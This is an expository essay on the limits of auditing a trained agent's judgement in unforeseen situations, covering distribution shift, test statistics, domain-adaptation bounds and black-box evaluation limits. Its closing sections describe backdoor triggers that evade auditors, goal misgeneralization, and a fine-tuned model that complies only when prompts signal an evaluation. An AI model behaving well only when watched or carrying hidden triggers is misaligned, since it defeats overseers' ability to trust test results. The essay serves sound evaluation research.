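# What auditing can establish about a trained agent's judgement in novel situations

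## What it means to audit an agent's judgement

To audit an agent's judgement, someone other than the agent examines it and states a conclusion about how well it will choose when no rule or rehearsed response settles what to do. People have long examined one another in this way. A check pilot puts a captain through an engine failure in a simulator, and a panel of senior doctors asks a junior doctor what she would do with a patient whose symptoms fit no textbook. More recently, companies, governments and outside assessors have begun to examine artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. Any agent will sooner or later meet a situation that neither its trainers nor its examiners foresaw. The examiner has to reach a conclusion before that happens, and the difficulty is knowing what evidence can support it.

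An agent is a person or machine that chooses actions in pursuit of a task. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) uses "agentic" only for AI systems that work toward a goal without a pre-defined script, such as one that carries out a whole literature review on a single request. A learned agent is a machine whose behaviour comes from training, in which a program gradually adjusts the machine in response to examples or rewards. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down, so an auditor cannot look it up in a procedure manual.

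*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system. An audit, as the paper uses the term, may involve both. The paper's proposal concerns AI companies as whole organisations. An audit of judgement is narrower because it examines only the agent, and more awkward because its conclusion concerns decisions the agent has yet to make. A test score is evidence for such an audit, but someone must still state what it implies about those future decisions and take responsibility for that conclusion.

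### A claim that fits no heading

Suppose an insurer has an agent handle its household claims. The agent could be a newly hired claims handler or a language model with access to the customer files and the payment system. Its instructions cover fire, storm, theft, burst pipes and accidental damage, with a payment table for each. In the agent's second year, a customer writes that the maker of her electronic door locks has gone bankrupt and switched off its servers, which left every lock in her house shut. She paid a locksmith to cut through two doors and took her children to a hotel for three nights. The instructions don't mention this kind of loss. There was no theft or storm, and the damage to the doors was deliberate.

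Judgement means choosing well at this point. A sensible handler might pay the hotel bill at once, ask for the locksmith's invoice, and refer the question about the doors to a senior colleague, with a note explaining why the policy wording doesn't settle it. Other responses are defensible too, but not filing the claim under "theft" because that is the only heading that mentions locks.

Good judgement requires both capability and propensity. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a model's capabilities as what it would usually succeed at if it tried, and its propensities as how it tends to behave. Two agents may both be able to read an insurance policy, see the gap in it and draft a note about it, while only one does so. The other puts the claim under the nearest heading because its training rewarded closing files. An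 examination in insurance law would measure the agents' capability but not their propensity. Propensity isn't enough either, since a scrupulous agent will still judge badly if it misreads the policy.

Judgement is also different from obedience to rules. The insurer could add an instruction to refuse any claim that fits no heading. That rule would settle the lock claim, and the auditor could easily check the decision against the instructions, but the customer would have to pay for her own hotel. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the document that sets out the values Anthropic tries to give its Claude models, describes this trade-off. Clear rules make behaviour predictable and violations easy to spot, but the people who write them cannot anticipate everything. Judgement adapts to new situations, "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". The loss of evaluability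 matters most to an auditor, because the freedom that makes judgement useful in the lock case also leaves the auditor without a rule to check the decision against.

Askell and Carlsmith mostly favour judgement, but keep firm rules for some areas, such as those where mistakes would be very serious. They favour judgement partly because they suspect that a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this does the person no good, may come to treat self-protection as part of its character and act on it in other situations. The insurer's catch-all refusal might have a similar effect on a learned agent. Whether it does is an empirical question about how that particular agent extends its training to new cases, and an auditor would want evidence beyond the developer's expectation.

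### What can be new about a situation

An agent's distribution is the range of situations it meets and how often each occurs. Suppose the claims agent learned from 40,000 settled claims, in which burst pipes were common and lightning strikes rare. That mixture is its training distribution. If the auditor holds back 500 of the claims and tests the agent on them, the test distribution is almost the same. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution in training or testing and the one in use. A case is out-of-distribution when it falls outside the range that training covered.

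A test on kept-back cases can therefore look more independent than it is. If the insurer's fraud team always wrote up suspicious files in its own template, the agent could learn to recognise the template rather than fraud and still pass, because the kept-back files use the template too. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) warns more generally that splitting one dataset at random can leave the same artefact in both halves.

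For an audit, a situation is novel if it differs from the agent's training in a way that matters to the decision. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) raises the question of whether a noticeable change in the world counts as a novelty if it leaves the agent's performance unaffected. For an audit, it does not. If the insurer changes the colour of its claim form, the right decision stays the same, and an agent that makes mistakes because of the new colour has a much simpler fault than poor judgement in novel situations.

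A novel situation often combines familiar parts in a new way. For example, a storm lifts the roof tiles, a burglar climbs in through the gap, and rain ruins whatever the burglar left. The agent's instructions cover each event, but the agent has to work out how the events connect. This is usually what statisticians call covariate shift, in which the inputs change while the rule connecting them to right answers stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision system trained on daytime pictures that then has to work at night.

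A situation can also look ordinary even though the relation between cues and right answers has changed. This change is usually called concept shift. For example, a crisp, itemised receipt used to be good evidence of a genuine purchase, but it is poor evidence once anyone can generate one in seconds. Similarly, if a court strikes down an exclusion clause, a claim that the agent rightly refused in March becomes payable in April. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a language model trained on data from before 2023, which may still place the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain although he plays for Inter Miami.

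A learned agent can fail in the same way when the right answer hasn't changed but a convenient cue no longer accompanies it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and still ran competently to the end. Its behaviour in training had been consistent with either goal, getting the coin or reaching the end of the level.

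The lock claim belongs to neither group, because the agent has no category for it. Flehmig and colleagues call a change in the categories semantic shift. They consider it a greater threat to reliability than covariate shift, which a well-trained system can cope with, because semantic shift invalidates what the system learned. The boundary between the two is less firm than the terms suggest, because somebody could also describe the lock claim as an odd mixture of "lost keys" and "supplier went out of business", both of which insurers know well. Whether the agent finds that description is part of its judgement.

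An agent that acts step by step can be affected by more kinds of change than a system that only labels pictures. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five components that can change, shown here with possible examples for the claims agent: the starting conditions (a different mix of customers), what the agent observes (phone transcripts instead of forms), how its chosen actions take effect (a payment system that delays transfers), how the world responds (claimants who begin to answer refusals with lawyers' letters), and what earns reward (managers who stop valuing speed and start counting complaints). Wibowo and colleagues compared three learning algorithms in small simulated grid worlds and found that their ranking varied with the component that changed, so an auditor who calls an agent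 "robust" tells the reader little without naming the change.

### New to the agent, or new to the test designer

None of this settles who the situation must be new to. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes between handling situations that a system has not encountered and handling situations that neither it nor its developer has encountered. For an audit, a situation is new if the person who designed the test did not foresee it.

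An auditor might read about a bankrupt lock maker in a trade magazine, write the case up, make sure that nothing like it appears in the agent's training, and put it in the test. The auditor already knows the case, but it is new to the agent, so the auditor can directly observe how the agent handles it. A surprise test works on the same principle, because its designer withholds its content and timing from the agent and from those who trained it. A test that is new to the agent is harder to pass and perhaps harder to build, but it can still be built.

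Novelty to the designer limits what an audit can test. A test plan is a list of situations or a recipe for producing them, and designers cannot list a situation they have not thought of. If the lock claim is new to the designer, it will be missing from the plan whether or not the agent could have handled it. The agent may even be better prepared than the designer. A language model may have read about such bankruptcies in its training text, and an experienced handler may have seen one at a previous employer, but the audit would contain no evidence of this.

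What is novel to an agent depends on its history, so results for one agent do not transfer directly to another. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) points out that two agents face the same novelty only if they have had identical experiences, so it defines novelty by changes in the environment. An auditor who wants to compare a human claims handler with a language model on an unfamiliar claim should first find out what each has encountered before, though possibly nobody has checked this for the model.

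The car industry has built the designer's side of the distinction into a standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It deals with hazards that arise although no component is faulty. The vehicle does what its makers built it to do, but this is wrong for the situation, for example because the vehicle fails to perceive its surroundings correctly. ISO notes that such causes are relevant to functions that use machine learning. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they cause hazardous behaviour and whether they are known. "Known" refers to what people know about the scenarios in advance, not to what the vehicle has experienced.

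Engineers evaluate the risk from known hazardous scenarios explicitly and modify the vehicle until that risk is acceptable. They cannot do this for unknown hazardous scenarios, so the standard asks them to show through statistics-based testing, such as varying a scenario's parameters at random, that the remaining risk is low enough. Each hazard they find this way moves from unknown to known. Reichenbächer and colleagues add a caution that applies well beyond cars: the number of scenarios in a group does not by itself determine the risk, which also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how much harm follows.

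Chance can therefore expose a system to some situations its designer did not foresee. But a random generator varies only the parameters someone chose, so a generator of household losses built in 2005 would probably not have produced a lock that depends on a distant server. Long trials on public roads don't have that limit, but they reveal only situations that already exist and are common enough to occur during the trial. The standard gives no measure of how large the set of unknown hazardous scenarios is. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review whose title uses the standard's usual abbreviation, counts sixteen suggested methods for evaluating the residual risk and none for determining the number and probability of the hazardous scenarios. ISO also requires a process for monitoring vehicles in use, effectively admitting that some hazards will survive every test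 before release.

Carmakers can narrow the problem by stating where the vehicle may operate. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. The carmaker promises nothing about Chinese signs, which are outside the detector's declared domain. Its promise does cover a rare European sign, even though the detector may never have learned that sign from the handful of training pictures that show it. The lock claim is like the rare sign because it is a household claim from an ordinary customer, which is clearly within what the insurer said the agent could handle.

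### From the cases observed to the cases that matter

An auditor observes an agent's judgement in some cases and draws a conclusion about its judgement in others. That conclusion rests on an assumption about how the two sets of cases are related, and it can be no more reliable than that assumption.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains the problem with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green. This record fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain date and blue if examined later. The hypotheses agree about every emerald on record and disagree about those examined after that date. Nobody believes that emeralds are grue, but the same problem is common in testing. Five hundred correct decisions fit both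 the hypothesis that the claims agent decides by the policy's purpose and the hypothesis that it finds the nearest heading and applies the table. The two hypotheses imply different decisions on the lock claim, and the auditor could not learn which is true from another five thousand routine claims.

More data of the same kind does not solve this problem. Mukundan and colleagues state the point precisely for hidden explanations of observed behaviour. If two explanations agree on everything observable but differ on what lies behind it, no procedure that uses only those observations can be sure of picking the right one, even with perfect knowledge of how often each observation occurs. The auditor therefore needs information from outside those observations, and Reynolds names four common sources: cases sampled directly from the target situations, deliberate variation of the features that might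 matter, background knowledge about why certain differences are dangerous, and repetition across new settings or periods. A dozen strange claims invented for the purpose would help the insurer's auditor more than the five thousand, but would still leave rival hypotheses about other kinds of strange claim.

All reasoning from experience arguably has this defect, but people get by, largely because background knowledge fills the gap. How much background knowledge is available depends on the agent being judged. *On the Measure of Intelligence* illustrates this with chess. We can infer general intelligence from a person's strong play because a person has no other way of becoming good at chess, but a machine may have become good in a way that doesn't imply general intelligence. Examiners of people constantly rely on such knowledge, mostly without noticing. When they give the same examination to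 a machine, the assumption that made it informative may no longer hold.

Reynolds gives a commercial example of an unchecked inference. Vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucination, meaning invented or false content, because the tools drew their answers from retrieved documents. A later evaluation showed that the inference was wrong, finding hallucination on more than 17% of queries. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young find that many safety tests of language models rest on a similar unstated premise, that behaviour in the tested situations extends to the relevant situations in the world. They call this premise "situation-generalization". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state such premises as explicit conditions in their findings, and to withdraw a finding automatically if a key condition fails.

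What the auditor must assume depends on what the auditor wants to claim. Four claims are possible, in rising order of strength:

1. The agent did well on these cases.
2. The agent will do well on cases like these.
3. The agent will notice when a case is unlike these.
4. The agent will do well on cases unlike these.

The claim that the agent did well on the test cases is a report of fact and needs only sound marking. Marking is straightforward for a burst pipe but much harder for a decision with no agreed reference answer, which is the response a marker uses to judge the agent right or wrong. To claim that the agent will do well on similar cases, the auditor must also assume that the test cases fairly represent future ones and that the agent will behave in use as it did during the test. The auditor can then use statistics to work out how many cases are enough.

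The claim about noticing would be very useful to the insurer even on its own. An agent that recognises the lock claim as unfamiliar can use a fallback, meaning what it does when it does not trust its own decision, such as stopping, asking or handing the matter over. It can do this without knowing how to settle the claim. But noticing is also a form of behaviour in unforeseen cases, and an agent that has flagged every odd case the auditor could invent may still miss the next one. An agent might also settle the lock claim sensibly without noticing that it was new, so competence does not guarantee noticing.

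When people say they trust someone's judgement, they usually mean they expect that person to do well in cases unlike earlier ones. An auditor can at least collect examples of situations that the designer foresaw and kept from the agent. But nobody can collect examples of situations that no one foresaw, so a claim that the agent would decide well in them needs some explanation of why this agent, given its history and inner workings, would continue to make good decisions outside the test.

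## What a clean test record can prove

Suppose the insurer's auditor draws 299 claims at random from last year's files, runs them through the claims agent and finds every decision sound. The auditor can say quite precisely what this record supports if next year's claims will resemble last year's and the trials are independent. The record supports much less if next year's claims will be different, and how much less depends on facts the auditor usually cannot measure.

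### The rule of three

Let p be the unknown probability that the agent mishandles a claim. It handles one claim correctly with probability 1 − p, and all of n independent claims with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants to know the largest p for which a clean record would still have at least a 5% chance, which is the conventional threshold. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. To support the claim that p is under 1%, the auditor needs 299 clean trials, or 473 trials in total if one goes wrong.

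The auditor would report this result "with 95% confidence", meaning that an agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. People often misread the phrase as a 95% chance that this agent's failure rate is below 1%, but that chance also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before the test.

The 1% is also an average over all the claims. Suppose one claim in 200 fits no heading, and an agent with no judgement mishandles all of those but settles the rest correctly. Its failure rate is 0.5%, and it has about a 22% chance of getting through all 299 trials without a mistake. If it did, the insurer's certificate of "under 1%" would be accurate.

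Trials can easily lose their independence if the auditor writes test claims as variations on a few templates. An agent that handles one variation well will probably handle the others from that template well too, so the later ones add little evidence. Kaur gives the usual correction, which divides the number of cases by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of variations per template and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With 25 variations and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 299 trials then count as about 88 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur calls this a first approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean record less informative.

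### One failure in a billion hours

A failure rate of 1% is probably tolerable for an insurer but not for an airline. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) explains where aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours comes from. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about ten million hours. If the design has a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and the regulator expects none of them in the life of the fleet, each can occur no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a tester would need about three billion failure-free hours to support that figure, or about 340,000 years with a single copy of the system.

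In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test aircraft computers against a slightly stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. That target implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114,155 years to appear. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, and a single failure is too little data for a dependable estimate. Rushby puts the practical limit of such testing at a failure rate of about one in 10,000, and even that requires tests that reproduce exactly the mix of cases the system meets in use.

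Testing is more practical for agents that act rarely and that an auditor can test quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input an hour needs about 32 years of testing to meet their target, and one that receives one input a month needs 16 days. Flight controls don't benefit, because they receive ten inputs a second. A claims agent is a better candidate, since an auditor could probably run a year's claims through it overnight. But as Butler and Finelli point out, somebody must also decide whether each answer is right, and an experienced claims handler can't do that as fast as the tests run.

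Engineers have looked for ways to do less testing. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to data from an earlier experiment. For one program, the trend reached the target only after 23 faults had been removed, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. It would take this long because testing finds the frequent faults early and leaves the rare ones, not because the trend was poorly chosen. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

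Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli report, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than they would expect if the failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this happens because some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails, the input is probably a difficult one, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too. An insurer that has a second language model check the first should expect the same problem, and an unfamiliar claim such as the bankrupt lock maker's is the sort of input on which both could fail.

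A tester also cannot establish that versions fail independently by observing no coincident failures. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and coincident failures occur once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no coincident failures. A tester who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

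Rushby describes a later proposal by Littlewood to assess a different claim. The developer argues that the software may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs, and the assessor estimates the probability that it is. Since perfect software cannot fail, the probability of a failure is no greater than the probability that the software is imperfect. A mathematical proof that the code meets its specification can raise the assessor's confidence in a way that testing cannot. Rushby expects the method to suit small, simple programs that monitor larger ones, with requirements taken directly from the safety analysis. It is hard to see what the equivalent proof would be for an agent whose job includes handling situations its requirements don't cover.

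### What the record adds to earlier belief

Littlewood and Strigini also asked a question that an insurer would find more natural than one about confidence limits: after a period without failure, how long is the next one likely to be? They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer who starts with no view about what it is. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of at least t further hours without failure is

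t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After a thousand clean hours, there is therefore an even chance that the next thousand will be clean, but only about a one in a thousand chance that the next million will be.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that it is unrealistic to assume an observer knows nothing about a system before testing it. They therefore worked out what someone would have to believe beforehand to give a system even odds of surviving a million hours after watching it run for a thousand without failure. In one of their examples, the observer must already put the chance at about 46%, and the test raises it to 50%. Nearly all of the final confidence existed before the test, so anyone who relies on the 50% figure needs to know where that earlier confidence came from.

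Further confidence might come from other evidence, such as the developer's history, but that is usually thin too. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in each of five projects, and the observer began with no view of the method, the probability that the sixth will succeed is 6/7. In general, the probability after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Combining this history with a long clean test gives an observer more confidence than either alone, though Littlewood and Strigini find that the improvement is not dramatic. A one-in-seven doubt about the method is very large compared with a target of one failure in a billion hours. Their conclusion concerns such strict targets, and combining evidence should help more when an insurer wants a failure rate under 1%.

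Kaur separates what the record contributes from what the auditor already believed. Kaur works for a security vendor, but anyone can check the algebra by hand. Suppose the auditor is weighing two possibilities, a higher failure rate p₁ and a lower one p₀. After n clean trials, the odds on the higher rate are multiplied by the likelihood ratio

[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n.

Kaur's example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests for testing language models. If the question is whether a model responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts or to 0.05%, a clean result multiplies the odds on the higher rate by 0.77. An auditor who began by giving the higher rate a 50% chance would now give it about 44%. If the question is whether the rate is 1% or 0.5%, the same clean result divides the odds on the higher rate by about 14, and the auditor's 50% falls to about 7%. Whether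 the test is worth running therefore depends on how rare the harm is.

The numbers of clean trials that Kaur derives for several conclusions show how quickly the demands grow:

| Conclusion from a clean record | Rate in question: 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is below this figure, with 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds on this rate, against half of it, fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
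| Odds on this rate, against half of it, fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The bottom row would suit a regulator who starts with even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Kaur calls the most that a single result can shift belief within a fixed testing budget the "evidential ceiling". Suppose the budget is 100,000 independent prompts and an auditor is comparing two possible harm rates, one half the other. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result cannot halve the odds that it is the true one.

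Kaur also argues that a clean record can be stronger evidence than an observed failure, but this depends on the question. If the question is whether the failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts favours the lower rate more strongly than a run with one failure does. Both runs favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts. The comparison doesn't mean that a clean record could cancel out a serious failure that somebody has reproduced, since one reproduced example nearly settles whether the agent can do the harmful thing at all.

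### Choosing cases as the results come in

So far the auditor has drawn cases at random, but a good examiner who sees a candidate hesitate over a question asks a harder one on the same subject. Kaur's formula allows for this if we replace the two failure rates with the probability that the whole procedure catches a bad agent and the probability that it wrongly incriminates an acceptable one. If a campaign of skilled probing would catch 90% of bad agents and incriminate only 10% of acceptable ones, then one campaign that finds nothing divides the odds that the agent is bad by nine. A fixed set of prompts aimed at a 0.1% harm rate would need about 4,400 clean results to reduce the odds as much.

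The campaign must count as one trial even if it contains a hundred questions, because each question depended on the last answer. The 90% figure also needs evidence, ideally from trying the campaign on an agent that the auditor knows has the fault. An auditor can't run that test for a weakness that nobody has thought of.

Ordinary statistical tests are also invalid when the auditor uses earlier results to choose cases or decide when to stop. An auditor who recalculates the usual significance test after every case, and stops as soon as it shows a problem, will eventually report a problem in an agent that has none. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* by treating the audit as a series of bets.

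Suppose the insurer requires at least 90% sound decisions in every sizeable group of claims. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1. Before each case, the auditor picks a group, perhaps water damage in rented flats, and bets the whole sum that the agent is worse than required there, say only 70% sound. An unsound decision multiplies the sum by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a sound one multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the agent is 90% sound in that group, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. If the agent does better than that, the auditor expects to lose. This is true however the auditor chooses the next group. By Ville's inequality, if the agent meets the requirement in every group, the chance that the sum ever reaches £20 is at most 5%, so the auditor can stop and reject the agent if it does. Four unsound decisions in eight cases would be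 enough, since they turn the £1 into nearly £30.

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a language-model system that picks out social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Across 81 notes and 28 categories, the system agreed with human readers 88% of the time, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. They set the required level at 83%. An automatic auditor that learned from each result soon concentrated on the weak categories without being told which category a question belonged to. Across all their experiments, the method sometimes reached a valid conclusion after as few as 20 cases.

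Passing such an audit proves less than failing it. Zhou and colleagues test two opposing claims. The "model's null" is that no sizeable group falls below the required level, and a big enough win for the auditor refutes it. The "auditor's null" is that this auditor's way of choosing cases will find a weak group within a set budget. Refuting it shows that the agent has passed this particular audit, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do so with any useful power before the auditor has used up the budget. They also prove that, with a large enough budget, passing would establish general robustness if the auditor were certain to home in on any weak group. Most auditors are not. In the researchers' simulations, auditors with less capable ways of choosing cases often passed systems that had a weakness built in.

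Even an ideal auditor of this kind looks only for weak groups above a minimum size, which was 5% of cases in the experiments. An insurer could set the minimum lower and pay for a longer audit. But claims like the lock maker's might make up one in 50,000 cases, and the auditor can only bet on groups that are present in the pool.

### Carrying the result to a new setting

All this arithmetic assumes that the cases in the audit come from the same distribution as the cases in use. Kaur notes that without this assumption, a clean record places no upper limit on the failure rate in use. The agent might fail only on kinds of cases that are very common in daily use but almost absent from the tests. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 messages from real users, and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the users' messages. The users'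 messages were ordinary ones, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tests represent real attacks.

Littlewood and Strigini had made the same point about conventional software. A program's reliability is specific to the environment it runs in, so the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. In 1993 they knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

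Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what such a calculation would require. Their result covers systems that sort cases into two classes, such as "pay" and "refuse". Apart from an allowance for sampling error, it is

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½D + λ.

- The error in the old setting is the share of wrong answers on cases like those in the test. The auditor measures it by marking the agent's answers.
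- D measures how far the two settings differ in the cases they contain. Take any two rules that the system could have learned, and compare how often they disagree with each other in the old setting and in the new one. D is twice the largest difference that any pair of rules produces. The auditor can estimate it without knowing any right answers, roughly by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the classifier does no better than chance, D is small.
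- λ is the total error, old setting plus new, of the single rule that does best across both. It is small if one rule could serve in both settings.

The auditor cannot estimate λ without right answers from the new setting, as *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) points out. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that a term of this kind is unavoidable in bounds of this general form.

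The court ruling shows why λ matters. Suppose 30% of claims depend on an exclusion clause that a court strikes down at the end of March. Claims that were rightly refused in March must then be paid in April. April's claims look exactly like March's, so D is zero. But any single rule must be wrong about the affected claims in one month or the other, so λ is at least 0.30. If the agent's error rate in March was 2%, the bound allows an error rate of at least 32% in April, and the agent will come close to that if it keeps refusing those claims. An auditor who had the April claims, but correct answers only for March, would find nothing wrong.

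Ben-David and colleagues were mostly interested in problems where λ is likely to be small. Their example is a spam filter trained on one group of email users and then used for a new user, who will generally agree with the others about what counts as spam. That expectation comes from background knowledge about people and email, and it is probably correct. An auditor could have similar grounds for thinking that a sound rule for storm damage in Kent will also work in Cornwall, but would have much less to go on when nobody has had to decide that kind of case before.

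An auditor also can't calculate the bound for unforeseen situations, because estimating D requires a sample of cases from the new setting, though not their answers. Even with a sample, the allowance for sampling error can be too large for the bound to be informative. With 10,000 unmarked claims from each setting and a fairly simple family of rules (one with a VC dimension, the standard measure of a family's flexibility, of 100), the allowance alone is about 1.8, whereas an error rate can never exceed 1. The formula is therefore more useful to an auditor as a list of things to find out than as a way to calculate a limit on the error rate.

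### Failures that the tests almost never reach

Ben-David and colleagues limit how badly an agent can do in a new setting. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, instead asks how wrong an auditor can be about it. A black-box auditor, who examines only inputs and outputs, faces one of two agents. One is safe. The other behaves identically except in certain trigger cases, where it does harm. Let ε be the share of trigger cases in the tests, δ their share in use, L the extra loss per trigger case on a scale from 0 to 1, and m the number of tests, which the auditor draws at random. Then for at least one of the two agents, the auditor's estimate of the risk in use will be wrong, on average, by at least

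(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The factor (1 − ε)^m is the chance that all m tests miss the trigger cases. When they do, the two agents produce identical records, although their risks in use differ by at least δL. If each agent is equally likely, the auditor's estimate will then fall on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks at least half the time, and it will be off by at least half the gap when it does. These two factors of one half account for the 4.

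Suppose trigger cases make up one test in 10,000 but one case in five in use, the unsafe agent does the maximum harm in each, and the auditor runs 1,000 tests. Then ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.2, L = 1 and m = 1,000. The chance of missing every trigger case is 0.9999^1,000, or about 0.905, and δL/4 is 0.05, so the average error is at least 0.045. The agent will do harm in a fifth of the cases it meets in use, yet the auditor has about a 90% chance of seeing only good behaviour. By the rule of three, the auditor would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one trigger case.

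Srivastava's example is a self-driving car whose makers test it on data with very little snow and whose buyer lives where it snows all winter. An auditor who thinks of snow can escape the bound by testing the car in snow. Srivastava has a separate result for auditors who choose their tests and adapt them to what they see. The minimum error for these auditors is (εL/4)(1 − mε), which for the same figures is about 0.00002, some 2,000 times smaller.

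The drop occurs because Srivastava scatters the trigger cases at random over everything the agent could meet, so that no choice of tests can help. The auditor then can't target the triggers, but on average they are also as rare in use as in the tests, so the total risk is small. To make triggers common in use that an adaptive auditor still cannot find, Srivastava has to assume a deployment environment with a secret key, which it uses to generate inputs that an auditor without the key has no practical way of constructing. This assumption fits a deliberate backdoor, but an insurer's customers don't generate inputs this way.

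Both bounds also concern the worst case, and Srivastava says they don't imply that typical trained models behave like this. So the title is broader than the result that matters most for ordinary audits. The large error arises when the auditor samples passively from a distribution that under-represents something important. An auditor who knows what is under-represented can correct the sample, but one who doesn't is no better off than the passive auditor, however hard he or she works on the cases that did come to mind. The bound therefore matters, as the lock claim does, for situations that nobody foresaw.

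### Agents that no test can tell apart

Srivastava's auditor could at least find the difference with enough luck or foresight. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers agents that act on different norms, meaning standards or goals, yet behave identically in every test the auditor runs. The proof repeats the emerald problem with norms in place of colours. Any audit covers a finite set of interactions, and two agents that respond identically throughout that set leave the same records.

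In Santos-Grueiro's illustration, an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid that contains lava. The examiners test it on 1,000 layouts, all with blue guardrails lining the bridge. Once the agent is deployed, only half the layouts have guardrails. One agent avoids lava wherever it is. Another has learned to follow the guardrails and gets lost without them. A third aims to take as few steps as possible, keeping to the safe path where guardrails are dense and taking a risky shortcut where they aren't. All three would pass all 1,000 tests. The guardrail-follower is merely fragile, while the shortcut-taker has a different goal, but the test records can't show the examiners which one they have.

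Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that the range of possible agents includes two that agree on every test and differ elsewhere. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. He presents the result as conditional, not as a universal impossibility, and notes that it holds only if nothing, such as a built-in tendency of the learning process, fixes how the agent behaves outside the tests.

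He does show that someone can build a model with such a split. He used ordinary fine-tuning to produce a small language model, based on Llama-3.2-3B, that complied perfectly when the prompt was explicit about being an evaluation and less reliably when the prompt only implied it. His result doesn't establish how often such a model arises by accident.

Making tests look like real use helps protect against agents that behave well only when they know they are being tested. Santos-Grueiro shows that the less an agent's observations reveal about whether it is in a test, the less its behaviour can differ between testing and use. But this does little to protect against poor judgement in novel situations. Snow looks different from dry road, and a claim about bankrupt lock makers reads differently from one about a burst pipe. An agent with no idea it was ever tested can still notice these differences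 and may act differently because of them.

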